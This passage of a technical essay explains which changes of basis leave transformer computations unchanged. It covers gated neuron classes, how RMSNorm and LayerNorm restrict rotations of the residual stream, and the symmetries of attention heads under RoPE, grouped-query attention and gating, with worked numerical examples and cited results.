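| negative | negative | positive, usually weak |

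The last two rows are usually weak because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects examples for each combination separately. The paper illustrates it with a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". In 67.7% of this neuron's activations, the gate input was positive and the value input was negative. This is unexpected because the gate and value vectors both point away from "again", which suggests that the two inputs would usually have the same sign. In the strongest activations with this combination, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

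Both inputs were negative in about 17% of cases. The strongest of these examples occurred where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". The two negative factors multiplied to a positive activation, which made "again" more likely. Someone who looked only at the neuron's largest positive and negative activations overall would have missed this pattern.

The sign of the activation is a matter of convention. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze described the same neuron with its value and output vectors negated, so the examples involving "meanwhile" had positive activations in that paper and negative ones in the later paper. Both descriptions are correct, because negating both vectors is one of the layer's symmetries.

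Gerstner and Schütze's classification of neurons avoids this problem. It compares the direction of a unit's output vector with those of its gate and value vectors, and treats two vectors as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Output vector compared with value vector | Aligned with the gate, in either direction | Not aligned with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | enrichment | conditional enrichment |
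| Opposite direction | depletion | conditional depletion |
| Neither | proportional change | orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron reduces it. The conditional versions add or reduce the value direction when the gate detects a different direction. Rescaling or reversing a unit's value and output vectors together leaves its class unchanged, but mixing units that share a gate could change their classes, so the classification depends on the gates being distinct.

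In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons wrote to a direction they also detected, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached as much as half. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. All twelve models had many such neurons in their early-middle layers and shifted towards depletion near the end. The researchers suggest that the earlier neurons add related information about a concept, such as "Dublin" when the stream represents "Ireland", but they had not yet tested this by removing the neurons.

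Gerstner and Schütze also found that a unit's gate and value vectors were usually almost perpendicular, though both could still detect the same concept. If the gate vector is (1, 0) and the value vector is (0, 1), each has a cosine of 0.71 with a concept along (1, 1). The unit has a strong positive activation only when both input coordinates are positive, so it detects the concept more selectively than a unit with two identical vectors would. They call this *double checking*. One neuron that promotes "well" worked this way. Its largest activation was on "Oh" in a text that continued "Oh, well". They chose their examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so it is unclear how often double checking explains the perpendicular vectors. When it does, neither vector alone points along the concept the neuron detects.

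## The residual stream and what LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to it

Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons using the angles between the directions a neuron reads from the residual stream and the direction it writes to. These angles are properties of the model only if stretching or shearing the stream always changes the output. Whether it does depends on the normalization steps, because everything else that acts directly on the stream is linear.

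### One matrix inserted everywhere

Leave normalization aside for now. Let h be the vector in the stream. A block reads W_in h, computes some nonlinear function F of it, and adds W_out F(W_in h) to the stream. Take any invertible matrix M and make three changes to the weights:

- Multiply the token embeddings by M, so that the stream starts at Mh.
- Replace every matrix W_in that reads from the stream by W_in M⁻¹.
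- Replace every matrix W_out that writes to it by MW_out, and multiply any output biases by M as well.

The block now reads W_in M⁻¹Mh = W_in h, exactly as before, and the stream becomes

Mh + MW_out F(W_in h) = M(h + W_out F(W_in h)).

After every block, the new stream is M times the old one. The matrix that computes the final scores also reads from the stream, so its M⁻¹ cancels M and the output stays the same. Elhage and colleagues described this freedom for arbitrary invertible matrices in 2023, while their 2021 paper mentioned only rotations.

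All blocks must share the same M, because the stream is a sum and its terms must be in the same coordinates. The argument also requires every read and write to be linear, which Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 is unusual. Even ResNets, the closest comparable architecture, apply a nonlinear activation function to the running sum or whenever a block reads from it.

### RMSNorm permits rotations but not stretches

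Without its *gains*, the learned numbers that multiply each coordinate, RMSNorm turns a vector h with d entries and length ‖h‖ into

N(h) = √d · h/‖h‖.

A rotation R doesn't change lengths, so N(Rh) = √d · Rh/‖h‖ = R·N(h). Rotating before normalizing therefore gives the same result as rotating after, and the next matrix can undo the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that one can rotate the residual stream of any transformer with this kind of normalization without changing the model's output, a property it calls *computational invariance*.

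No matrix applied after the normalization can compensate for stretching one axis. Suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. A compensating matrix B would have to satisfy N(Mh) = B·N(h) for every h. Doubling the first coordinate doesn't change the direction of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so B would have to be the identity. But M sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), which normalizes to about (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1).

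The same reasoning excludes every matrix that isn't a rotation or a multiple of one. The two sides of N(Mh) = B·N(h) must point the same way for every h, so B must be a multiple of M. Their lengths then agree only if M changes every vector's length by the same factor. Uniform scaling satisfies this exactly if we ignore the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

In a stream of width 1,536, M has about 2.36 million adjustable numbers without normalization. Normalization restricts M to rotations, which have about 1.18 million, so roughly half of the freedom remains.

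### When cosine similarity is well defined

Researchers often use the cosine similarity of two features' directions to judge whether the features are related, but stretching or shearing the space can change that similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and a matrix that keeps the first fixed and maps the second to (1, 1) raises it to 0.71. Without normalization, a network could store two features at either angle and still compute the same function, so whether they are perpendicular would be arbitrary.

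The dot product of a row of W_in with a column of W_out measures how strongly one component reads what another writes. It does not change under any invertible M, because M⁻¹ and M cancel. The cosine of the same two vectors is preserved only under rotations and uniform scaling.

Training can narrow the choice among equivalent networks even where the architecture does not. Bento and Seabra (2026) observe in *Gauge Quant* that weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, penalizes rotated versions of a network equally but not stretched ones. It favours the equivalent networks with the smallest weights. A cosine could therefore reflect a regular outcome of training in a network without normalization, though it would not be a property of the function the network computes.

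Learned gains complicate these comparisons. Doubling the first gain in a normalization step and halving the first column of the W_in that follows changes nothing downstream, but the rows of W_in now point in different directions. Their angles are meaningful only after the gains are multiplied into the matrix. A comparison of a neuron's gate vector with its output vector, such as Gerstner and Schütze's, should therefore include the gains in the gate vector.

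### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. For x = (3, 1), the mean is 2, and subtracting it leaves (1, −1). The standard deviation is 1, so the normalized vector is also (1, −1). The 45-degree rotation used earlier turns this vector into (√2, 0).

If we rotate before applying LayerNorm, the vector (3, 1) becomes (√2, 2√2), or about (1.41, 2.83), with a mean of 2.12. Subtracting the mean leaves (−0.71, 0.71), and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives (−1, 1). RMSNorm gives the same result whether we rotate before or after it.

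| | Normalize, then rotate | Rotate, then normalize |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | (1.41, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| RMSNorm | (0.63, 1.26) | (0.63, 1.26) |

Without the rotation, LayerNorm maps (3, 1) to (1, −1) and (1, 3) to (−1, 1), so the two inputs remain distinct. After the rotation, both normalize to (−1, 1), and no later matrix could recover the difference between them.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which removes a vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with LayerNorm only if it keeps the line along this direction in place, since otherwise the normalization would remove a different part of the original vector. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, concludes that the remaining freedom consists of the rotations of the other d − 1 dimensions, though the formulas omit LayerNorm's gains. In GPT-2, whose stream has 768 dimensions, this freedom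 makes 293,761 of the 117 million parameters redundant, or about 0.25%, according to van Nierop's calculation.

Mean subtraction removes the component of the residual stream along the all-ones direction, which makes the same angle with every coordinate axis. It therefore singles out one direction but treats every coordinate the same, so it doesn't give the stream a privileged basis in the sense that matters for interpreting single units.

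The mean of a residual stream vector affects its cosine similarity with other vectors, even though LayerNorm removes it. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but subtracting their means gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The network's output depends only on the mean-subtracted vectors, so in a model with LayerNorm, one should subtract the means before comparing directions in the stream.

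### Folding LayerNorm into the weights

As Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021, one can merge everything in LayerNorm except the division by the vector's size into the adjacent weights. Ashkboos and colleagues do this systematically:

1. They subtract the mean from every token embedding and from everything a block writes to the stream. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the stream then always has mean zero and LayerNorm has nothing left to subtract.
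2. They multiply the gains into the matrix that reads the normalized vector. The learned offset that LayerNorm adds after the gains becomes a constant that the matrix's bias can absorb.
3. They multiply the last gains into the matrix that computes the final scores.

This leaves plain RMSNorm and doesn't change the model's output. In the example, the embedding (3, 1) becomes (1, −1) in advance, and normalizing and rotating it then gives (√2, 0) in either order. Models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the final scores need two after this change, because the first and third steps alter the matrix differently for each use.

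The folded model permits every rotation, including those that move the all-ones line, because it no longer has a step that subtracts the mean. Van Nierop's smaller group applies to a model that keeps its LayerNorm steps. The two results are consistent if we treat mean subtraction as linear arithmetic that can be done inside or outside LayerNorm, and the extra restriction as a result of doing it inside.

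Gains before a reading matrix are even less of an obstacle to rotating the residual stream. They don't privilege a basis, even though they act on each stored coordinate separately, because the unrestricted matrix that follows can undo the gains, undo the rotation and apply the gains again in the original coordinates.

### Compression and quantization in rotated coordinates

SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) uses this freedom to make models smaller. It runs sample text through the model to find the stream's *principal components*, perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the activity lies along them. It then rotates the stream so that each component becomes a coordinate, and deletes the coordinates with the least activity along with the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices.

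They had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but the activations at different blocks didn't line up well enough. So each block gets its own rotation, and an extra matrix on the path around the block converts the stream from one set of coordinates to the next. Van Nierop shows that such matrices add as many parameters as they add freedom, so they don't enlarge the set of functions the model can compute.

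With 25% slicing, LLaMA-2 70B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 3.32 to 4.60, and the model kept 96% of its performance on a set of standard tasks without further training. Ashkboos and colleagues had first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest weights in the stored coordinates, which drove perplexity into the thousands after only a few deletions. The stored coordinates are therefore much worse units for deletion than principal components, which are chosen to concentrate the activity, but they may be no worse than random directions.

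Some directions in the residual stream matter more than others, even though the stream can be rotated freely. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) disturbed the stream of Llama 3.2 3B by a fixed amount in different directions and found that the effect on the predictions varied. They then used this sensitivity, along with activity, to choose which directions to delete. With 30% pruning, perplexity rose from 11.8 to 30.1, compared with 57.2 for SliceGPT. The important directions depend on the model's trained weights and rotate with them.

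*Quantization*, which stores numbers with fewer bits, benefits from rotations for a different reason. Suppose a vector has 1,024 entries, one equal to 32 and the rest 1 or −1. A 4-bit grid with seven steps on each side of zero needs a step of about 4.6 to reach the largest entry, so it rounds all the others to zero. A random rotation spreads the large entry over all the coordinates. Typical entries are then about 1.4 and the largest is around 5, so a step of about 0.7 is enough.

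Bento and Seabra trace several methods back to SliceGPT's invariance. QuaRot applies rotations built from randomized Hadamard matrices, which mix all the coordinates evenly. SpinQuant learns the rotations that best preserve the quantized model's performance, and ReSpinQuant learns a separate rotation for each layer. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the same invariance for compression, looking for rotations that let simpler, structured matrices replace the weights. These methods would fail badly if the stream's coordinates had a fixed role in the computation.

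### Gains that folding cannot remove

Folding works because the gains act on a copy of the stream that goes straight into a matrix. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition, which is called *post-norm*. The normalized vector goes into the next block but also continues along the stream, where there is no matrix to fold the gains into before the next addition.

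Suppose the gains are 2 and 1. They turn the normalized vector (1, −1) into (2, −1), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (2.12, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which the gains turn into about (2.83, 0). The next block's reading matrix could correct the difference, but the copy that continues along the stream would still be wrong.

A similar problem arises when a model normalizes a block's output, with gains, before adding it to the stream. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do this in addition to normalizing each block's input. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the outputs. Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 normalize only the inputs. (Qwen3 also normalizes queries and keys, but this happens inside attention and doesn't act on the stream.)

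To find what freedom is left, let z be a block's output and D the diagonal matrix of its gains g₁, g₂, and so on. The stream receives D·N(z). If we rotate the stream by R, it should receive RD·N(z) instead. We may change the output weights, which replaces z by Qz for some matrix Q, and choose new gains D′. The result is right for every z only if

D′·N(Qz) = RD·N(z).

By the argument for RMSNorm, Q must be a rotation, apart from a uniform scale that the gains can absorb, and RD = D′Q. Multiplying each side by its own transpose removes Q and gives RD²Rᵀ = D′², or RD² = D′²R. For the entry of R in row i and column j, this means

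rᵢⱼ·gⱼ² = g′ᵢ²·rᵢⱼ.

If row i has nonzero entries in columns j and k, then gⱼ² and gₖ² both equal g′ᵢ². A rotation can therefore mix two coordinates only if their gains have the same size. The whole stream shares one rotation, so this must hold for every normalized output in the model. If all the gains differ in size, only reorderings and sign flips are possible. Post-norm with RMSNorm gives the same equation, where Q is the rotation at the previous normalization. If the post-norm step is LayerNorm, as in the original transformer, flipping the sign of a single coordinate is also impossible because it would move the all-ones line.

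| Normalization | Changes of basis left for the stream, besides uniform scaling |
|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix |
| RMSNorm on inputs | rotations |
| LayerNorm on inputs, kept in place | rotations that preserve the all-ones line |
| LayerNorm on inputs, folded into the weights | rotations |
| RMSNorm with unequal gains on outputs | reorderings and sign flips |
| LayerNorm with unequal gains on the stream itself | reorderings and flipping all signs together |

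In the last two cases the stream has an architecturally privileged basis, contrary to the usual claim that transformer streams lack one. This matters less when the gains are nearly equal, because a rotation then causes only a small error, as it does for gated units whose gates nearly agree. Replacing the gains with full matrices would restore the freedom to rotate the stream, but that would be a different architecture with many more weights.

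In models that normalize only the outputs of their blocks, the blocks read the residual stream without normalizing it, so one can stretch any coordinate by a factor, multiply the corresponding gains by the same factor, and divide the reading weights by it. This would leave the model's output exactly unchanged if not for the normalization before the final scores. The architecture gives less reason to rely on cosine similarities in such a stream than in one where every block normalizes what it reads.

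### Rotations between separately trained models

If no axes are special, two models trained from different random starting weights should have residual streams in unrelated bases. Gaussian starting weights favour no direction, so if training favoured none either, a trained network and any rotated copy of it would be equally likely outcomes. However, experiments at Anthropic found that training does favour the stored axes to some extent. Symmetry alone doesn't determine whether the two models represent the same things once one corrects for the rotation.

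In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, McCann claims that they do. The study compares nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. Pythia-70m is a language model with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of width 512. The study also covers a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets.

McCann ran the same text through two models and calculated the rotation that brought one model's activations closest to the other's, using a standard method called orthogonal Procrustes. Comparing one Pythia model with the eight others at seven points in the stream gave 56 rotations. McCann then trained a sparse autoencoder on the first model and used it to reconstruct the activations of the others. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 without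 the rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 with it.

The rotations also looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix, taken over all entries, was 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation, and their eigenvalues were statistically indistinguishable from those of random rotations. Neither test is demanding, because a reordering that leaves no coordinate in its place also has a distance of exactly 32, and one that moves all 512 coordinates in a single cycle has evenly spread eigenvalues. A third, more informative test found that the nearest reordering was only about 7% closer than the identity, no better than expected for a random rotation. This is good evidence that the models' coordinates don't correspond one to one.

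The evidence that the models share the same features is weaker. In the small bracket model, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 even when reconstructing Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Real activations from other models scored 0.98 to 0.99 after the rotation. A high score may therefore reflect little more than a matching mean and covariance.

McCann also checked whether individual autoencoder features were active on the same inputs in both Pythia models. Applying the rotation raised the average correlation from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. Depending on the point in the stream, 15% to 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation captures something the models share, but much of the detailed activity doesn't match.

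One result conflicts with the claim of a random rotation. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different models and compared the directions they use to write features back into the stream. Without any rotation, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 4,096 others should typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by proposing that the output directions agree while the autoencoders' input directions are in a rotated basis, but a rotation of the stream would rotate both. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights and kept much of them, in which case the cosines would not be evidence about the models.

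The study also leaves open how the fitted rotations relate to the weight symmetry. That symmetry uses one rotation for the whole stream, whereas McCann fitted a separate one at each point. For the bracket models, McCann searched for reorderings, rescalings and rotations that would turn one model's weights into another's, but the remaining error was more than 260 times the threshold set in advance. This was partly because the models shared fixed embedding and output matrices, which any rotation would misalign. The search may have missed a better match, or the models may have similar streams without being rotated copies of each other.

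## Queries, keys, values and heads in attention

Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect queries, keys or values, because the matrices that compute them undo the rotation. These vectors are shorter and have their own coordinates. In the original form of attention, those coordinates can change even more freely than the stream's, because no normalization step restricts them.

### The freedoms of one head

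A head uses a query q and a key k only through their dot product. Take any invertible matrix M, multiply every query by M, and multiply every key by the transpose of M's inverse. The score stays the same:

(Mq)·((M⁻¹)ᵀk) = qᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀk = q·k.

For example, let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. If M has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), the query becomes (2, 3) and the key becomes (1, 1). Their dot product is still 5, but their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

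The values have the same freedom for a different reason. The head averages the values with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, then multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O. For any invertible matrix C,

W_O C⁻¹(a₁Cv₁ + a₂Cv₂ + …) = W_O(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …).

The attention weights come from a nonlinear function, but each weight is a single number that multiplies a whole vector, so C factors out of the weighted average and cancels.

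Bento and Seabra rotated both the values and the MLP's hidden vectors to make models easier to quantize. They could merge the value rotation into the matrices on either side, so it added no computation at run time. The MLP rotation required an extra multiplication at run time because the layer's activation function and gates prevented them from merging it into the earlier weights. At full precision, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 4.08 with or without the rotations. With 4-bit weights, its perplexity was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. This comparison used a single passage of 2,048 tokens and does not show how much the value rotation contributed.

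A head's function therefore depends only on two products of its four matrices. W_QᵀW_K determines how strongly each token attends to each other token, and W_O W_V determines what the head moves between them. Elhage and colleagues described heads in these terms in 2021.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) counts the redundant parameters. In a head with D dimensions, M and C each have D² adjustable numbers. If H heads divide the width of the stream equally, a fraction 1/(2H) of the attention weights is redundant, which is half for a single head and about 4% for twelve. In GPT-2, which has twelve blocks of twelve 64-dimensional heads, about 1.2 million parameters are redundant, four times as many as van Nierop counted for rotations of the stream.

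Biases don't remove this freedom, because M and C can act on them too. A bias b on the keys has no effect. It adds the same number, q·b, to every score for a given query, and adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output.

Morrow also describes a standard choice of coordinates for queries and keys. A singular value decomposition writes the score between stream vectors h and h′ as

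s₁(a₁·h)(b₁·h′) + s₂(a₂·h)(b₂·h′) + …,

where the aᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the bᵢ are too, and the sᵢ are positive. Query axis i can then measure the stream along aᵢ, and key axis i along bᵢ. If the sᵢ all differ, only the order of the axes and their signs remain arbitrary. These axes come from the trained weights, as the principal components used in SliceGPT come from the activations, so the architecture doesn't privilege them. They also depend on angles in the stream, which are properties of the model only if normalization rules out stretching it.

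### The theorem that there are no other symmetries

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that an attention layer normally has no other symmetries. If two layers with the same number of heads compute the same function for sequences of every length, the first can be turned into the second by reordering its heads and applying one matrix M and one matrix C within each head. The theorem assumes that a head is no wider than the stream, that both products in each head have the highest rank the head's size allows, and that no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product. Random starting weights almost certainly meet the last two conditions.

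The proof uses a result about the independence of heads. If several heads' query-key products all differ and their outputs add up to zero for every input, then each head's value-output product must be zero.

If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. None of the value-output products is zero, so the query-key products can't all differ, and each one in the first layer must equal one in the second. Subtracting the heads in each matching pair shows that their value-output products must also be equal. If two pairs of matrices of the same size have the same product, and that product has the highest possible rank, an invertible matrix converts one pair into the other. Applying this to the query-key and value-output pairs gives the invertible matrices M and C.

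The condition on query-key products is necessary because two heads that always attend to the same tokens can exchange their contents. If each has 64 value dimensions, together they are equivalent to one head with 128, and any invertible 128-by-128 matrix can mix those dimensions. Gated units that share a gate have the same ambiguity.

It also returns gradually as the attention patterns become more alike. Suppose we rotate a value coordinate x in the first head together with a value coordinate y in the second by 45 degrees, and undo the rotation in the output weights. The error in each output is half the difference between two averages of the same quantity, one weighted by the first head's attention and the other by the second's. For the output that should receive x, that quantity is x + y. If the heads attend to nearly the same tokens, the two averages nearly agree and the error is small.

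### Token positions and heads

Although the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, attention singles out the token positions. For each query, the head computes one score per token, and softmax exponentiates each score separately.

Rotating this list of scores would change the function, and no later matrix could correct the change. The scores (2, 0) and (0, −2) differ by a constant, so both give the attention weights (0.88, 0.12). After a 45-degree rotation they become (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), which give the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.94, 0.06). A later matrix would have to turn both of these lists of weights back into (0.88, 0.12). An invertible matrix can't map two different lists to the same one, and a non-invertible matrix that did so would also merge lists that must stay distinct.

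Each attention weight therefore measures how much of a given position's value the head uses. But after the first block, the vector at a position may contain information from other tokens, so a large weight on the position of "Paris" doesn't prove that the head is using the word "Paris".

The architecture also fixes the division into heads, because each head has its own list of attention weights. Under the theorem's conditions, two layers that compute the same function have the same heads, apart from their order. This guarantee is stronger than the one for bilinear layers.

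A head is therefore a natural unit for describing how information moves between tokens. Tran and colleagues (2024) describe their result as showing that each head plays a unique role, which is reasonable if "role" means a contribution that the other heads can't replicate for every input. A person may not be able to describe that role in a sentence, because a head with 64 value dimensions can copy many features at once, and several heads can share what people think of as a single task. The theorem is also about all possible inputs, and heads in a trained model may behave almost identically on ordinary text.

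The meaningful objects within a head are its attention weights, its two matrix products, and the subspaces of the stream it reads from and writes to. Multiplying W_Q by M recombines its rows but doesn't change the subspace they span. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Yamagiwa and colleagues that compares heads using such subspaces, so the comparison doesn't depend on the coordinates inside the heads.

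### Rotary position encoding

The scores described so far depend on the stream vectors alone, so the model needs a way to represent word order. The original transformer adds a vector for each position to the token embeddings. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this addition leaves the symmetries unchanged, because it only alters the input to attention.

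Most recent language models use *rotary position encoding* (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides the coordinates of every query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate in each plane. For a query q and a key k that are t positions apart, the two rotations combine into a single rotation R(t), and the score is q·R(t)k.

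If we multiply the queries by M and the keys by (M⁻¹)ᵀ, the matrix between q and k becomes MᵀR(t)(M⁻¹)ᵀ. This equals R(t) only if

MᵀR(t) = R(t)Mᵀ,

so Mᵀ has to commute with the rotation for every distance t.

Consider a head with four dimensions. The usual formula gives its two planes speeds of 1 and 0.01 radians per token. Write r(θ) for the rotation of a plane by the angle θ, and divide Mᵀ into four 2-by-2 blocks:

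- A acts within the fast plane.
- B carries the slow plane into the fast one.
- C carries the fast plane into the slow one.
- D acts within the slow plane.

(Here C is a block of Mᵀ, unrelated to the matrix that acts on the values.) For a distance of one token, the blocks A and B must satisfy

A·r(1) = r(1)·A and B·r(0.01) = r(1)·B.

The same equations hold with both angles reversed, because a matrix that commutes with a rotation also commutes with its inverse. Adding r(θ) and r(−θ) gives 2cos θ times the identity matrix. Adding the two equations for B therefore gives

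2cos(0.01)·B = 2cos(1)·B.

The cosines are about 1.00 and 0.54, so B must be zero. C must be zero by the same argument, so no allowed change can mix the planes.

Subtracting r(−θ) from r(θ) gives a multiple of the quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). A must therefore commute with this quarter turn, so its rows have the form (a, −b) and (b, a). Such a matrix rotates the plane and scales it equally in all directions. D has the same form.

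The four-dimensional head has four adjustable numbers for its queries and keys, two per plane, instead of the sixteen in an arbitrary matrix. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number falls from 4,096 to 64. Tran and colleagues (2026) prove that these changes to the queries and keys, together with reordering the heads and applying any invertible matrix to the values, are all the symmetries of attention with RoPE under conditions similar to those of the 2024 theorem. RoPE doesn't restrict the changes to the values because it doesn't rotate them.

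RoPE therefore privileges planes but not the axes within them. Changing the basis within a plane leaves that plane's contribution to a score unchanged, because stretching the queries shrinks the keys by the same factor and rotating one rotates the other. That contribution can therefore be interpreted, but the plane's two coordinates can't be interpreted individually.

The planes have to stay separate because they rotate at different speeds. If two planes rotated at the same speed, B could be nonzero and the planes could be mixed. The two slowest planes in a 64-dimensional head come close to this. Over 1,000 tokens they turn by about 0.13 and 0.18 radians, a difference of less than 3 degrees, so mixing them would cause only small errors in a short text.

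RoPE also lets the key bias affect the attention weights, because it rotates the bias by a different angle at each position, so the bias no longer adds the same number to every score.

Tran and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reduced redundancy lets attention with RoPE represent more functions, which might help explain RoPE's popularity. But the reduction is modest, from about 4% of the attention weights to 2% with twelve heads. Less redundancy also doesn't by itself show that the extra functions are useful.

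### Cosines between keys

Even with RoPE, lengths and cosines in query or key space can change without changing the function the network computes. Consider the keys (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0). The first two coordinates form one plane and the last two form another. The third key has a cosine of 0.45 with the first key and 0.89 with the second. If we multiply the keys by 4 in the first plane and divide the queries by 4 in the same plane, every score stays the same. But the third key becomes (4, 0, 2, 0), and its two cosines swap.

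This matters for KeyDiff, which saves memory by using the cosines between keys to choose which stored keys and values to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They don't dispute that it works well in practice. Training may regularly produce weights that make these cosines informative, partly because weight decay favours some equivalent sets of weights over others. Researchers would have to show that this holds across training runs, since the function alone doesn't guarantee it.

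### Aligning separately trained heads

If the coordinates inside heads are arbitrary, separately trained copies of a layer should use different ones. Tran and colleagues tested how much of this difference their symmetries could remove. In six-layer image and text models with four heads per layer, they reset the first attention layer to new random weights and retrained it with everything else frozen. They then averaged the weights of two such copies in varying proportions and measured the rise in loss between them, called the *barrier*.

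| Alignment before averaging | Share of the barrier left |
|---|---|
| Reorder the heads | 41 to 96% |
| Reorder the heads and rotate within them | 10 to 16% |
| Reorder the heads and use all the allowed changes | 7 to 12% |

The ranges cover four datasets, with and without RoPE. Matching the heads alone helped little on most datasets, while changing coordinates inside them removed most of the barrier. This is consistent with training producing similar heads expressed in different coordinates.

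Freezing the other layers makes the copies easier to align, because every copy must work with the same surrounding layers. When the researchers retrained whole models, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and three large text datasets. Those models may differ in more than their coordinates, or the search may have missed a better alignment.

### Variants that change the freedom

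Current models modify attention in ways that affect which changes of basis are possible. The table applies when no two heads share an attention pattern and the normalization gains differ in size.

| Variant | Queries and keys | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Original attention | any invertible matrix per head | any invertible matrix per head |
| RoPE | rotation and scaling in each plane | as in the original |
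| Grouped-query attention | one shared change per group | one shared change per group |
| Normalized queries and keys, no RoPE | reorder and rescale coordinates | as in the original |
| Normalized queries and keys, with RoPE | quarter turns and scaling in each plane | as in the original |
| One output gate per head | as without the gate | any invertible matrix per head |
| One output gate per coordinate | as without the gates | reorder and rescale coordinates |

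#### Grouped-query attention

In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the amount a model has to store while generating text. If four query heads share a key head, changing the coordinates of its keys affects the scores of all four, so all four must multiply their queries by the same M to keep those scores unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives this condition for rescaling, and Bento and Seabra give the corresponding condition for rotating the values. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads has a quarter of the independent changes it would have if every head had its own keys and values.

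The coordinates remain arbitrary, but the heads in a group now share them. If two heads in a group produce queries that point in the same direction, they do so in every equivalent version of the model. This comparison is meaningless for heads in different groups.

#### Normalized queries and keys

Qwen3 and some other models apply RMSNorm to every query and key, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Leaving out RoPE for the moment, let gᵢ be the product of the query gain and the key gain for coordinate i. The score between a normalized query and a normalized key is

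g₁q₁k₁ + g₂q₂k₂ + ….

Suppose the gains are 2 and 1, the normalized query is (1, 1) and the normalized key is (1, −1). The score is 2 − 1 = 1. A 45-degree rotation turns the two vectors into (0, √2) and (√2, 0). In each coordinate, one of the rotated vectors is zero, so the score is 0 for any gains. With equal gains, the original score would also have been 0, so the rotation would not have changed it.

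As with gains on a block's output, a rotation can mix two coordinates only if their gains have the same size. If all the gᵢ differ in size, the only remaining freedom is to reorder the coordinates, flip their signs, and move part of a gain from the query to the key. The queries and keys then have an architecturally privileged basis.

RoPE, which acts after the gains, already restricts M to rotations and scaling within each plane. If the two query gains or the two key gains in a plane differ in size, the only rotations still allowed are by multiples of 90 degrees, because these swap the two coordinates or flip their signs without mixing them. Normalization also makes cosines between keys more meaningful when they are measured before the gains, because none of the remaining changes affects them. Moving gains between queries and keys would change cosines measured after the gains.

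#### Gates on the attention output

Some models multiply each head's output by a gate before applying the output matrix. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model with one gate per head, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the token's stream vector. Multiplication by a single number commutes with every matrix, so the values can still be expressed in any basis. The gate shrinks all of the head's attention weights by the same factor.

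A gate for each coordinate, by contrast, gives the values a privileged basis. In the notation of *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026), the layer replaces the joined head outputs Y with Y ⊙ σ(XW), where X contains the stream vectors, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. Each coordinate of a head's output is a linear quantity multiplied by its own gate, like a hidden unit in a gated MLP. By the argument for gated units, one can reorder these coordinates within a head and multiply each by a nonzero number, but cannot mix them. A single value coordinate is therefore a neuron in the same sense as an MLP hidden unit.

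*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) compared gates at several points in attention. The models had 15 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The right-hand column of the table below follows from the symmetry argument.

| What the gates multiply | Perplexity | Coordinates the gates privilege |
|---|---|---|
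| Head outputs, each coordinate | 5.76 | values |
| Head outputs, one gate per head | 5.79 | none |
| Values, each coordinate | 5.82 | values |
| Values, one gate per head | 5.81 | none |
| Queries, each coordinate | 5.98 | queries and keys |
| Keys, each coordinate | 6.02 | queries and keys |
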